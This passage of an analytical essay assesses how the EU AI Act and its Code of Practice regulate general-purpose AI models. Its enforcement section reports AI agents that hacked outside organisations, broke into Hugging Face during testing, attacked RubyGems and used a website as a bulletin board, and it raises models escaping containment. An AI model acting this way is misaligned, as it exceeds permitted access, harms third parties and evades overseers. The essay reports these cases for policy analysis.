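
- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs;
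- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The first duty, documentation, resembles the model card that France, Germany and Italy were willing to make compulsory. But the Act sets minimum contents for the documentation, and the Commission can fine a developer that neglects it.

For most models, the Act requires much less than the Parliament's Article 28b. Developers of models below the upper tier do not have to reduce risks to health or safety, or let independent experts test their models. Philipp Hacker complained in Verfassungsblog that the minimum standards were "a tiger too toothless". He wanted red-teaming and cybersecurity to be compulsory for all foundation models.

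If the German letter's signatories wanted the law to ensure the safety of every foundation model, the adopted law meets that demand only for the most capable ones.

### Risk management before release: partly met

The heavier duties are in Article 55 and apply only to models with "systemic risk". According to the unofficial copy, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

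These risks include those that arise while a company is developing a model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. A developer must therefore have dealt with the risks by the day it releases a model, but it needs no approval to release it, and the regulator may have little say before then.

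Bengio and colleagues had also asked in *Le Monde* for independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards. Article 55 does not mention outside experts. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, nevertheless described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, is a clearer source for such a requirement than Article 55.

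The Act also covers some dangers better than others. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models that can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on one another's products. The requirement that the risk can spread closely matches the broader letter's concern about a single point of failure, but the capabilities requirement narrows the definition. A model that misses heart attacks in women could harm patients through hundreds of medical products, but this is not obviously a systemic risk in the legal sense, because a much weaker model could have the same flaw.

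Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's list of large-scale harms that the most advanced developers must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list goes further than the joint letters on weapons and loss of control, but it omits the broader letter's main concern, an ordinary flaw shared by many products.

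### Information for downstream companies: met

Article 53 requires the documentation for downstream companies to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and to enable them to meet their own obligations. An annex sets the minimum contents. The ten-person firm with the medical chatbot is therefore legally entitled to this information from its supplier, however little bargaining power it has.

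A downstream company can also complain if its supplier refuses. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate channel under Article 89 for downstream companies to report a developer to the Commission. The general complaints tool, which is open to everyone, does not cover developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55.

Bengio and colleagues wanted the documentation to be complete, but the Act lets developers protect their trade secrets. It also exempts developers of open-source models from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. A firm that builds on a small open model can examine the weights and read the public summary of the training content, but the summary may be too general to show, for example, that most of the medical texts described men.

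### Heavier duties only for the largest: met

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Its developer must then notify the Commission. The Commission can also classify other models as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria that include the model's reach.

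The adopted law is close to what the signatories of the broader letter wanted. It combines the Spanish presidency's measure with the one Stanford CRFM preferred, and gives scientists a smaller version of the role Marcus had in mind. The Commission's power to add models also partly addresses Bengio's doubts about the criterion.

The tiers are based on a model's capabilities, not on which company developed it. A small company with an exceptionally capable model would have the heavier duties, while Google has only the light ones for its less capable models. The law neither fully exempts small developers, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted, nor applies the Parliament's full list of duties to everyone, as the AI4People Institute wanted.

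### Enforcement by an authority: met on paper

The published passages of the joint letters do not name an authority, but the binding law that the signatories wanted would mean little without one. For models, the authority is the Commission, acting through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out its main powers:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
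|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or to reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For smaller companies it is €15 million, which could be far more than 3 per cent of their turnover. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before it issues an order under Article 93, it normally holds a dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

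Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can deal with. This matters too, because most of the leading developers are American.

### How the Code of Practice works

Articles 53 and 55 leave many details open, such as what counts as an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill them in. According to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, which reprints the Commission's announcement, 13 independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, with input from over 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others.

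Two of the five people Marcus had named as signatories in 2023 helped write the detailed rules. Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risks, and Marietje Schaake chaired the group on developers' internal governance.

The experts went through three drafts and missed their May 2025 deadline. The US government had objected in April, and technology companies complained that the draft was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, according to PYMNTS's *Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy Join Call to Postpone EU AI Rules* (2025). The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

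The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers. The chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that states which levels of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use.
2. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
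3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, normally with the help of independent outside evaluators.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its framework. If they are not, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It gives the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release.
6. It monitors the model afterwards and reports serious incidents, within days in the gravest cases.

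Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Aleph Alpha, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta still had not signed a year later.

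A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties. But under Articles 53 and 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta therefore has more to explain than Google, as does xAI on transparency and copyright.

### Whether the Code is self-regulation

The Code of Practice is a means of complying with binding law, so Bengio could help write it without contradicting the German letter. The Paul, Weiss memo *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes the Code as guidance on existing duties that creates no new ones. If Anthropic withdrew from the Code, it would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55, and the Commission could still fine it for failing to do so. By contrast, a company that abandoned its voluntary commitments to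 the White House had no remaining duty that a regulator could enforce.

The adopted law does contain some self-regulation. Developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, do most of the testing and write the reports. Because Article 55 is so general, the Code of Practice largely determines how much the law actually requires. If the experts drafting the Code had made it weak and the Commission had accepted it, developers could have satisfied the law with weak safeguards.

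The timetable was also closer to the non-paper than the signatories might have liked. Developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, and it has to wait until August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025. The three governments had wanted a period without sanctions, but the Act set a fixed date for penalties and required no further political decision.

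### The request for a delay and the omnibus

In early July 2025, a month before the duties applied, the heads of major European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to postpone the Act by two years. They considered the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk applications unclear and overlapping, and wanted both sets delayed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) counted 44 chief executives among the signatories, while PYMNTS reported more than 45 companies.

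Their best argument was that the Code came out only 23 days before the duties it explained took effect. However, developers then had another year before they could be fined. The founders of more than 30 start-ups made a weaker argument in a separate letter, reported by SiliconANGLE, that the unclear rules on general-purpose models would lead to a patchwork of national regulations. That is unlikely, because the Commission supervises the developers of such models for the whole EU.

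The Commission did not postpone the duties for models, and Mistral signed the Code anyway. But the companies later got much of what they wanted for applications. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The omnibus seems not to have changed the duties for models. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 53. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), 41 organisations and experts urged the legislators to reject the package. Their examples were biometric identification and AI in schools, which are applications rather than models.

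Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models, while the strictest rules for applications have yet to take effect. This is nearly the reverse of what the three governments had wanted. Some rules for applications already apply, including bans on certain practices and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. But for now, the medical firm's supplier may have more to do under the Act than the firm itself.

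### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other required more than 30 other companies to explain how they complied with copyright law and provide summaries of their training data.

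According to Mondaq, the companies in the second group had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish had applied for a year by then. Some of their models may have been old enough to qualify for the longer deadline, but this is still a sign that some companies do not comply with a legal duty that carries no penalty.

The Commission also had to deal with the OpenAI incidents of that summer. In September it confirmed receiving a report about the German website that OpenAI's agents had used as a bulletin board. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The date matters because OpenAI had kept the incident quiet for weeks.

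OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, an attack by its agents on the software platform RubyGems in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This may not have breached the Act, which does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

According to Cornelißen, Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal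 requests.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said three days later that opening investigations was also possible, so the "investigation" reported in October was probably still at the information-gathering stage. The known steps up to late November include no fine or order to restrict a model.

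The main legal dispute is over whether the Act covers testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated, and some lawyers argue that the exception for research and development exempts such work from the Act. A Commission official told the press that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

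On that interpretation, the Act starts to apply to an unreleased model only when its developer fails to contain it. The Commission could then punish the failure and demand better security, but it would have had weak grounds to demand that security earlier. This is the most serious gap in the Act's answer to the demand for risk management before release. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

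The AI Office also has limited staff. Soares reported that it had 145 people in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Political pressure may also limit enforcement, since President Trump had just threatened the EU over an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

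### The scientists' return

Bengio, one of the people behind the 2023 appeals, sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, according to Punto Informatico. The 60-member panel can alert the Commission to a model that belongs in the upper tier, so he now has an official channel for the kind of warning he used to give in open letters.

In November 2026, Stuart Russell supported a new open letter, this time to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. Three organisations, including The Future Society, wrote it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to support an international body for AI.

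Their other demand was for the EU to build the capacity to check what developers say about their models, such as the amount of computation used and the test results. The signatories pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.
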